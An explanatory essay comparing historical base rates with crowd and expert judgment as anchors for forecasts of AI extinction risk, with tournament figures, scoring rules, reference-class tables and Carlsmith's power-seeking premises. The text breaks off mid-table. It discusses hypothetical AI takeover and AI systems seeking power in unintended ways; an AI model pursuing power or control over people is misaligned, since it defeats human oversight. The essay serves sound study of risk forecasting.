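# Should forecasts about AI risk anchor on historical base rates or on crowd judgment?

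## What a forecast can be anchored on, and why AI makes the choice hard

Researchers, executives and politicians who worry about artificial intelligence often state the worry as a probability, known as P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes P(doom) as suddenly mainstream. Anyone who doesn't want to make the number up has to start from either how often similar events have happened or the pooled judgment of other people. Different starting points have led to estimates that differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more.

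One tournament question illustrates the problem. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Among other things, they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 or cut the population below 5,000. All of them saw the same wording and had months to debate it. The median (middle) answer was 0.38% among superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. Among AI experts it was 3%, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

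A factor of eight matters to anyone who multiplies the probability by the size of the harm. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with an economist who helped run the tournament, discusses one example. Matt Clancy tried to work out whether faster science is good for the world, and his results changed a great deal depending on which group's forecast he used. Yet the gap between the two medians is not large by the standards of the field. The other published estimates that Hadshar lists run from 0.0005% to 10%, though they are for dates between 2070 and 2120 and for outcomes that are not all the same.

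### Base rates, and the view from outside

Suppose a couple want to extend their house. The builder lists the jobs (foundations, walls, roof, wiring), estimates a few weeks for each, and arrives at five months. This is the inside view, a prediction from the details and mechanisms of the case. A neighbour ignores the plans and asks about the last twenty extensions in the area. Three of the owners gave up, and the rest took nine months on average. This is the outside view, a prediction from the record of similar cases. The twenty extensions are the reference class, the set of similar past cases. A base rate is how often an event happened in that set, so the base rate of giving up is 15%. Collins's *The outside view* treats the method as a model with a single input. In its simplest form, that input is the average for similar projects, which is used directly as the forecast.

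The terms come from psychology. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that people treat each problem as unique, neglect past statistics and so base their predictions on their plans. Their best-known illustration, reprinted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, is a team that set out in 1976 to write a school curriculum on decision making. Its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert had already known this but hadn't used it. The team finished about eight years later. When Kahneman retold the story in McKinsey Quarterly, he explained that plans mislead because each possible problem is too improbable to plan for, but in a big project something will probably go wrong.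 Planners have since developed a formal procedure for basing forecasts on similar past projects. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its first use in project management, on a tram line in Edinburgh.

The meaning of "outside view" has changed since 1993. Some writers also use the phrase for taking other people's opinions into account, as the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* records, and at least one of them has proposed dropping it. The looser usage is especially misleading here because it makes a poll of experts sound like a historical frequency. An expert may have reached an estimate purely by reasoning about how AI systems work, and averaging a hundred such estimates does not produce a base rate.

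### Where the numbers come from

Most starting points for forecasts come from four sources. One is the historical record, and the other three are kinds of crowd judgment. A crowd judgment combines many people's forecasts into one, using a median, a mean or a market price.

Panels of superforecasters have a track record, mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two. Karger's examples are who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost and whether protests would break out in a certain country. Surveys of domain experts select people for their knowledge of AI, whether or not they have a forecasting record. The main survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public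 answer the same questions repeatedly.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as one dollar, if an event happens. A price of 30 cents means roughly a 30% chance, and a trader who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, says these markets grew from an obscure hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry in 2026. Their drawback for forecasting AI risk is limited coverage. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that the markets and Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts, offer only a small sample of questions of general interest.

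Language models' forecasts have recently become another possible anchor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), one model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026. That September, four leading models gave a median probability of 12.3% that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Human experts on the LEAP panel had given 5% on a similar question a few months earlier. Nobody can check the models' forecast any sooner than the others in the dispute.

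### Keeping score

Forecasters are comparable only if someone scores them. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose it rains:

- Anna had said 80%, so her score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
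- Ben had said 60%, so his score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

If it had stayed dry, Anna would have scored 0.64 and Ben 0.36, so a bolder forecast scores better only when it is right. Forecasters also get their best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but announces p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Averaging scores over many questions distinguishes good forecasters from lucky ones.

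None of this works for a question about 2100, because the outcome is not yet known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that an answer that takes decades may come too late to act on. They propose paying forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The 2022 tournament used it for its long-range questions. Some of its shorter-range questions can already be checked against outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 that had resolved by mid-2025.

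Even in 2100, we would learn little about which extinction forecast was better. If humanity is still here, the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast will score about 0.00001 and the experts' 3% forecast 0.0009, a gap more than a hundred times smaller than the one between Anna and Ben. If humanity is extinct, no one will be left to score the forecasts. Telling them apart with any confidence would take something like a hundred independent civilisations, of which we would expect about three to perish if the experts were right and fewer than one if the superforecasters were. Karger notes that when a rare event doesn't happen, someone who said 1% and someone who said one in a million look equally right. He adds that most forecasting research concerns questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, so there is very little evidence on how well anyone handles small probabilities. Both groups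 could be wrong in the same direction, so the truth need not lie between their medians.

### Which disaster, and disaster as against capability

Some of the spread in published figures comes from people answering different questions. When Karger and his collaborators reviewed earlier work on AI risk, they found definitions ranging from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction, and they spent about six months writing their own. In the 2022 tournament, an AI catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Extinction meant that humanity died out or fell below 5,000 people. Forecasts were much higher for catastrophe than for extinction because the threshold is looser. The median forecast for a catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts.

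"Existential catastrophe" is the hardest of the terms to define. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* put the risk from AI at 10% by 2120, defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, count only extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, by which they mean a world economy under $1 trillion a year, or a population under one million, lasting for a million years. If AI systems took permanent control of the world but left eight billion people alive, comfortable and powerless, Ord's definition could include that outcome. It would not meet Rosenberg and colleagues' definition, or the tournament's definition of a catastrophe.

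Which group sounds more worried also depends on the size of the harm. In May and June 2026, the LEAP panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median expert 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The superforecasters' low extinction estimates therefore don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

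The most important distinction is between capability forecasts, which are about what AI systems will be able to do and when, and risk forecasts, which are about the damage that follows. Experts and superforecasters now agree closely on capability. In spring 2026, both groups on the LEAP panel gave a median probability of 80% that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI was defined as AI that beats a strong professional at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, for at most five times the cost. Their median years for its arrival, if it comes, were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

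Forecasters who agree that powerful AI is likely can still disagree widely about its danger. In 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues brought together a group of people concerned about AI and a group of skeptics. The concerned group put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 88%, and the skeptics put it at 90%. Their final medians for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by the same date were 20% and 0.12%. If such a catastrophe requires powerful AI first, dividing the chance of catastrophe by the chance of powerful AI gives each group's rough chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists, about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the skeptics. Dividing medians is crude, but no refinement would close a gap of that size. A survey after the 2022 tournament also found that a gap remained when forecasters assumed AGI by 2070. Under that assumption, superforecasters raised their median for extinction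 by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, while experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

Capability still matters to the risk. The LEAP experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. But forecasts of capability can be checked sooner than forecasts of harm. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. A forecaster can therefore build up a record on capability within months, but it is an open question how well that record predicts the person's judgment of harm.

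### Where the record runs out

Only one extinction question in the tournament had a long historical record behind it, the one about causes outside human control, such as asteroids. Geologists and astronomers can estimate from millions of years of evidence how often large objects hit the Earth. The experts and the superforecasters gave virtually the same answer, about 0.004% by 2100. Karger takes this as evidence against the idea that experts simply inflate every small risk. Such agreement would also be expected if a good base rate leads people who think differently to the same number, though everyone may just have read the same published estimates.

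AI has no such record. Humans have never before built something that outperforms them across the board, so there are no past cases from which to count how often it ends badly. Nobody could have observed a human extinction either, since anyone who consults the record belongs to a species that has survived so far. This arguably makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety than it looks. To get a base rate, forecasters have to widen the reference class to include things that have happened before, and their estimate then depends on which class they choose. Both groups studied by Rosenberg and colleagues took an outside view of a kind. The skeptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group relied on the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Subjective-probability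 forecasts of existential risk* that there are limits to what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events.

Base rates and crowd judgment overlap. Good forecasters normally begin with a base rate, so a superforecaster median already reflects some history. A base rate also involves judgment, because somebody chose the reference class. The actual disagreement is about which number to start from and how far to move away from it.

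Probability theory gives an exact measure of how far evidence should move a forecast. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Evidence multiplies those odds by a factor equal to how many times more likely one would be to see that evidence if the event were coming than if it were not. Someone who starts at 0.38% and ends at 3% has accepted evidence with a factor of about eight. Someone who starts at one in ten thousand needs a factor of about 300 to reach 3%. For AI extinction, the evidence is largely arguments, often with several steps, about what very capable systems would do. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group was more willing to put weight on such reasoning, while the skeptics doubted that it was much use for forecasting and said that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would move them more.

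## The case for starting from historical base rates

People who plan a project know far more about it than outsiders do, yet they tend to underestimate its cost and how long it will take. In 1993, Kahneman and Lovallo compared forecasting from a project's own details (the inside view) with forecasting from the results of similar projects (the outside view). They thought it obvious that the outside view, used with equal skill, would usually give the more realistic estimate.

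Historical base rates help partly because they account for small risks that add up. If a project can go wrong in twenty independent ways, each with a 3% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 46%. The finishing dates of past projects already reflect unforeseen problems such as illnesses and quarrels, so a forecaster who starts from those dates doesn't have to predict each problem.

People also ignore information they already have. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes a study in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of the others in their subject. A second group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers. Although the questions gave them no new information, this group's expectations were 20% lower, which was still too high.

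The base rate is a starting point to adjust as you learn more about the case. Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, calls it a baseline prediction, the one you would make if you knew only the case's category. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York, your best guess at her height is the average for women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team, your guess should go up. Kahneman also warns against relying on the curriculum story, because it was a fluke that the base rate turned out to be almost exactly right. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

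### The record in large projects

The best evidence for the method comes from construction. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, found that rail projects cost an average of 45% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. The forecasts had not improved over the seventy years his data covered. If bad data or crude models had caused the errors, they should have shrunk over time, and overestimates should have been about as common as underestimates. Flyvbjerg concluded that some planners were too optimistic and that others deliberately understated costs to win funding.

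His remedy, set out in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, has three steps. The forecaster picks a class of past projects broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out how their outcomes varied, and places the new project within that spread. Of 172 finished roads, for example, 80% had overrun by no more than 32%, so a planner who will accept a one-in-five risk of overspending should add 32% to the estimate. For rail, the addition is 57%. The promoters of the Edinburgh tram line had put its base cost at £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, which made about £320 million. Reviewers who applied the 57% rail figure got £400 million.

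Britain made the method compulsory for major projects in 2003. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) studied 107 projects and found that the average overrun fell from 38% to 5% afterwards. Part of that fall is automatic, because a bigger budget is harder to exceed, but a forecaster's aim is to produce a budget close to the final cost.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 papers on the method and finds the results mostly favourable. The main condition is that the past projects closely resemble the new one. One study found that the method outperformed other methods only when they did, and another found that narrowing the class to get that resemblance leaves too few cases for a reliable estimate. The method can also reject good projects. Among 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, it screened out some good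 dams as well as some bad ones. Some critics also think that complexity and honest error explain overruns better than bias does, which would leave the method with less to correct.

Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes and that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Both problems apply to AI extinction. He also thinks the method helps most when people attempt something they have never done before, because optimism is likely to be greatest then, and AI developers are arguably doing just that. But builders are known to err toward optimism, whereas it is much less clear which way an inside view of AI errs. Developers have reasons to be hopeful, while people who have spent years on disaster scenarios may find them so vivid that they overestimate their likelihood.

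Successful forecasters of world events also use base rates, even for events with no close precedent. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, calls uniqueness "a matter of degree" in Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*. He reports that the superforecasters looked for comparable cases even for the stand-off between Greece's new socialist government and its creditors. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner note that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

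In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff cites that finding as a reason to start from base rates for AI too, and gives two more reasons. People anchor on some number anyway, and without a historical frequency they may just turn a feeling that the event is unlikely into a number, perhaps 1%. They are also poor judges of probabilities close to zero, and many estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are in that range.

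### When the event has never happened

Simple counting fails when the count is zero. If ten past inventions looked capable of ending humanity and none did, the observed frequency is 0/10, but that doesn't show that the eleventh is perfectly safe. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this problem. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without.

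The rule follows from assuming that the true rate p is constant and, before any evidence comes in, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of n trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging p over its possible values, and weighting each value by that chance, gives

∫p(1 − p)ⁿdp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿdp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's formula with s = 0. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys preferred a starting assumption that puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 1. It amounts to half an imaginary event and half an imaginary non-event, and it leads to (s + 0.5)/(n + 1).

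| Threatening inventions so far, none of them fatal | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

With no extinctions to count, the estimated risk depends almost entirely on the prior and the number of trials. The prior supplies the whole numerator, which is one imaginary extinction under Laplace's prior and half of one under Jeffreys', so Jeffreys' prior gives about half the risk. The denominator is mostly the number of trials, so counting ten times as many inventions cuts the estimate to roughly a tenth.

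The count also depends on judgment. Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. Jeffreys's rule gives 4.5% if these inventions are grouped into ten distinct categories, and 0.5% if they are counted individually, which makes about ninety. The choice of grouping alone changes the estimate by about as much as the superforecasters and AI experts differed in the 2022 tournament.

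A run of ten safe inventions is also fairly weak evidence. Even if each had carried a 37% risk, there would have been about a 1% chance that all ten proved harmless. However, these estimates ignore how long humans have already survived, and Freitas-Groff suggests treating them as upper bounds. The risk is much lower if the trials are years instead of inventions. He uses a rate from Toby Ord's work, based on the lifetime of *Homo sapiens*, of about 2.5 in a million per year, or roughly 0.02% by 2100.

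### Why a clean record may mislead

All these calculations use the fact that humanity has survived, which is the only outcome anyone could have observed. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Whether it matters depends on what the forecaster is unsure about.

Suppose each threatening invention carries a 1% risk of extinction on 1,000 planets and a 20% risk on another 1,000. After ten inventions, about 904 of the safer planets and 107 of the dangerous ones still have inhabitants, all with a record free of extinctions. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on should still bet on the safer kind, at odds of about eight to one. Ordinary updating on a clean record gives the same odds, so it makes no difference that only survivors can observe their record.

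Now suppose that all 2,000 planets are alike, and you don't know whether technology carries a 1% or a 20% risk on all of them. Either way, some will survive, and every survivor will have a perfect record. On one view, the record is therefore no evidence, and you should keep the estimate you had before the first invention, which is 50% if you began with Laplace's or Jeffreys's assumption. On the other view, you are more likely to find yourself alive in a universe with more survivors, so the eight-to-one update still holds. Philosophers disagree about which view is right, and a forecaster's estimate after ten safe inventions could be 4.5% or 50% depending on the answer.

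Forecasters can partly avoid the dispute by using events that would have left people alive to count them. Craters on the Moon show how often large objects strike, including some that would have been disastrous on Earth. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events that killed 1% of the world's population within a decade, and most people survived each one. People can also study the remains of many extinct species.

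Freitas-Groff describes a different selection effect. If asteroids had destroyed complex life on Earth every million years, nobody would be here to measure the risk, so any observers will tend to find that natural risks are low. That is no reason to expect low risks from recent technology, so a forecaster who uses asteroids as a reference class for AI may start too low. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases are less distorted examples because they are so recent.

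### Six reference classes for superhuman AI

Freitas-Groff's May 2023 document is the fullest attempt to apply the method to AI risk, though he describes it as rough and non-academic. He looked for classes of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to. For each class, he estimated how often extinction or serious failure followed, what share of the available resources the newcomer took, or both. The table gives his ranges for the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives.

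| Reference class | Extinction or its nearest equivalent | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| New, more capable species | 0 to 67% | near 0 to 50% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.056% | not estimated |
| Past inventions | 0.6% to 6.3% | 1.3% to 18% (chance of transforming the world) |
| States and corporations | not estimated | 4.7% to 50% |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1% | 34% to 69% |
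| Product defects | near 0 to 59% | not estimated |

He gives most weight to new species. About half of all large animal species died out soon after humans arrived, as did two thirds of genera (groups of related species). But humans may be exceptional. He knows of no other great ape that has driven a species to extinction, and averaging over all eight great ape species lowers the rate from one half to about 6%. Averaging over 450 primate species lowers it to 0.1%. He also counts invasive mammals, which bring new abilities into an ecosystem without being especially clever. Each predator introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

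Speed complicates the comparison because humans spread over tens of thousands of years. Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to the assumption that AI would take as long as a biological species, in which case the chance of extinction within fifty years is negligible. He gives the other half to the assumption that the pace depends on the amount of computation, in which case fifty years is plenty of time. He also notes that humans seem to have wiped out 62–80% of large animals in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, which is some evidence that an abrupt arrival is more dangerous than a gradual one. In the comments on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a reader suggested that other human species are a better match for our position than mammoths, because they met *Homo sapiens* as close competitors. Freitas-Groff agreed, but found their base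 rate very unclear.

**Known extinction threats** give the lowest figures. Extrapolating from past bioterrorism gives about a one in 90,000 chance per year that an attack kills everyone, and the estimates for asteroids and other natural causes are much lower. The argument for using this reference class is that killing every human is hard whatever the cause, so the rates for other causes suggest the right order of magnitude for AI. Freitas-Groff thinks they are probably too low for AI. Unlike an asteroid, an AI system with a goal might look for survivors.

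**Past inventions** are covered by the Jeffreys calculation above, which gives slightly higher numbers for a fifty-year period. There is better evidence for the chance that a major invention transforms the world, since some inventions have done so.

Freitas-Groff treats states and corporations as a kind of superhuman intelligence because they combine many minds and can do things no individual can. He uses them only to estimate control of resources. US government spending is about 44% of the economy, and companies hold more than half of the world's assets. However, these organisations consist of people, who often hand over their resources willingly.

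The record of **AI systems so far** provides little evidence about extinction. Freitas-Groff found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people, and none of the statistical curves he fitted to the deaths passed a test of fit. He puts very little trust in extrapolating them to eight billion deaths. He got his figures for control of resources by extrapolating from estimates of how much work machines can automate, and he thinks those figures are naive as well.

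For product defects, the base rate depends on which failure counts as the equivalent of an AI catastrophe. Within fifty years of production, 59% of car models are subject to a recall, but only 8% are recalled for a defect that could kill. About 1.4% of new drugs leave the market for safety reasons. The rate of customer deaths from recalled meat is about two in ten billion.

Combining the classes in different ways, Freitas-Groff estimates the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Estimates of the share of humanity's current resources that AI would control range from 5% to 60%. With the same classes and weights, changing the kind of mean moves the average for extinction from about 4% to 0.03%. The tournament medians of 0.38% and 3% both fall within the extinction range, though they are for 2100 rather than 2070. We can't use these base rates to determine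 whether the superforecasters or the experts were closer.

Historical base rates give some reason to doubt very high and very low estimates. Freitas-Groff finds single-digit and low double-digit percentages consistent with history. Only the fate of the large animals supports a much higher chance of extinction, and he thinks a forecaster who relies on it should have a reason for setting the other reference classes aside. He also doesn't think the risk is so small that only the size of the stakes could make it worth attention. Critics reply that such a wide range shows that the choice of reference class is arbitrary. He answers that the exercise at least shows which comparisons a person must accept to reach a high or low number.

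Based on historical precedent, an AI takeover looks much more likely than human extinction. In many cases, a more capable species or organisation has acquired a large share of the available resources, and many of the people or animals around it have survived. A forecaster who counts permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe therefore gets a much higher base rate from the same history than one who counts only extinction.

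### A base rate for the arrival of AGI

These reference classes assume that superhuman AI will arrive. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used similar reasoning to estimate when AGI might be developed. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

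Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains Davidson's model as a sequence of trials, each of which either produces AGI or fails. AI research began as a field in 1956, so if each year is a trial, there had been 65 failures by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule is a poor starting point because it implies that the field's founders had a 50% chance of success in their first year. Davidson instead chooses a much lower chance for the first trial, guided by how often other ambitious research programmes reach their goals. The prior is "semi-informative" because it uses this small amount of outside evidence but ignores the details of how AI works.

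Suppose the forecaster keeps Laplace's one imaginary success but adds more imaginary failures, so that the chance in the first year is 1/k. After n failures, the chance in the next year is 1/(k + n), and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is m/(k + n + m − 1). For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036:

- Laplace's rule, with k = 2, gives 16/82, or about 20%.
- A first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives 16/380, or about 4%.

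Davidson also tried defining a trial by the amount of research or computing power instead of by calendar time. Both had been growing quickly, so this definition puts more trials in recent and future years and raises the estimate. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8%, and other reasonable assumptions gave 1% to 18%. His *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives 20% for 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.

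One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* rejected the whole model, arguing that AGI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. That is a fair description of research, and the model's estimates do depend heavily on the first-trial probability. But a forecaster who refuses to choose one still needs a starting point, which will probably be harder to inspect.

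A reader's comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* used observation selection to argue that anyone asking when AGI will arrive should expect it sooner than the plain count of years suggests. If the number of people interested in the question keeps doubling until AGI arrives, about half of everyone who ever asks it will do so during the last doubling period. People who reasoned this way in 1990 would have been wrong, but the argument implies that they would be greatly outnumbered by later people for whom it was right.

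Davidson's prior gives a 20% chance of AGI before 2100, far below what forecasters now believe. The LEAP panel's median is 80%, under a somewhat different definition, and going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16. The prior deliberately left out how well AI systems were performing, so the gap is not a fault in it, but the gap does show how little a base rate can settle once there is strong evidence about the case itself. For forecasts of AI extinction, though, whether AGI arrives is the smaller uncertainty. Replacing 20% with 80% makes such a forecast at most four times higher, whereas Freitas-Groff's range for what happens after AGI arrives spans a factor of more than a thousand.

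## The objection that AI has no usable reference class

Angelina Jolie said that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure presumably came from records of women with the same gene mutation. If the doctors had compared her with all women of her age, they would have got a much lower figure from equally good data. Any single event belongs to many classes, and each can give it a different probability. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class in 1949.

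Höltgen (2026) discusses Jolie's case in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* and doesn't think the problem is real, because a forecaster can choose the class to suit the set of cases that matter. A clinic that treats 1,000 women with the mutation can use the 87% to plan for about 870 cancers without needing to know Jolie's one true risk. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) likewise find that statistical methods can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single individual. Superhuman AI will arrive only once, so a forecaster has no larger set of cases over which errors could average out.

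AI fits at least three reference classes. It is a new technology, and no technology has killed everyone. It is also a new kind of intelligent agent, and the arrival of the last one, *Homo sapiens*, was disastrous for large animals. Finally, it is the subject of a doomsday prediction, and all earlier doomsday predictions have been wrong. Freitas-Groff's estimates go up to 6% for the first class and 67% for the second, and the rate for the third is zero.

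### Balls from the same barrel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about extinction from AI, thinks the outside view works only for a narrow range of questions. His *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) begins with an experiment on Christmas shopping. People who described in detail where and when they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who just gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In a similar study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they usually did.

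Those students would have done better to ignore their plans and use their own record. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. The new essay is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other, and much the same causes affect them all. He trusts the outside view under those conditions but doubts that the experiments support it anywhere else.

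Flyvbjerg's 172 roads pass this test, because a new road differs from the old ones about as much as they differ from one another. One study that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed also supports Yudkowsky's insistence on close resemblance. Past inventions probably fail the test as a class for superhuman AI, because it would make plans, and even inventions as different as dynamite and the steam engine do not. Someone who regards AI as ordinary software would disagree. Applying the test therefore requires some view of how AI works, which the outside view was supposed to make unnecessary.

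When the cases don't come from one barrel, people can choose whichever class suits them. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis" and describes a game with three players:

- A commenter called taw put the belief in a coming technological upheaval in the same class as every other belief that a new world is about to arrive. The success rate of such beliefs was supposedly 0%, so we should expect nothing much to happen.
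- The economist Robin Hanson compared AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15. He extrapolated to a future economy that doubles every week or two.
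- Yudkowsky himself would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggest that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too cautious.

Whoever turns out to be right can say afterwards that AI belonged in their reference class all along. Yudkowsky prefers to reason from causes, even if this produces only vague predictions. He objects most to people who use the outside view as a reason to stop listening to other arguments.

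Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to stop the argument and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's side of it. He sees outside and inside views as ends of a scale. Outside views rely on surface features that have often proved useful, while inside views rely on less visible features and longer chains of inference. He asked how well abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had worked for other people. It's a fair question, because a causal argument that depends on an untested concept can be as weak as a loose analogy.

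History has also been a good guide to some much larger questions. People had detailed reasons to think that coal would run out in the 1890s and food in the 1960s, but the economy kept growing at 2–3% a year, as it had in earlier decades. But anyone who assumed that unprecedented things never happen would have ruled out powered flight, nuclear weapons and the Moon landing.

### What people call the outside view

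In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) recommends that people stop using the phrase "outside view". He had heard it used for counting similar cases, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. His impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

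He thinks this matters because the evidence for the outside view comes from reference classes with data. If someone says that AI extinction is very unlikely "on the outside view" but means only that it sounds weird, the claim gets its credibility from studies of something else. Distrusting weird claims may be sensible, but studies of railway budgets don't show that it is. Correcting for bias raises the same problem. A forecaster who halves the AI experts' number because experts exaggerate is guessing at the size of the correction, whereas a planner who adds 57% to a rail budget has data on it.

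Kokotajlo wants people to name the method they are using, for example "I'm deferring to the markets". Later reviewers on LessWrong, the forum where he and Yudkowsky published their essays, defended the phrase "outside view". One argued that looking for patterns is a different kind of reasoning from looking for mechanisms, and that "outside" and "inside" are good names for the two. Another thought it was enough to ask people what they meant. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own.

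Freitas-Groff replies to Yudkowsky that reference classes are a starting point, and that a forecaster should then adjust the odds according to the strength of other arguments.

His rates run from nearly zero to two thirds. Even a range this wide constrains a forecaster who is unsure which class is right, because their estimate should be the average of the rates, weighted by how much they trust each class. Suppose the comparison with large animals gives a 50% chance of extinction and every other class gives zero. The estimate falls below 1% only if the animal comparison gets less than 2% of the weight. So a confident skeptic needs a reason to rule out that comparison almost entirely.

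### Working from causes instead

If no past cases are close enough, a forecaster can try to work out how a catastrophe would happen and estimate the chance of each step. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for Open Philanthropy in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided one route to disaster into six premises and estimated the probability that each would be true by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones were. Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to assess the same premises. They worked alone first, then questioned one another as a team, and gave their final answers in May 2023.

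| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
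| 4. Some systems in use seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
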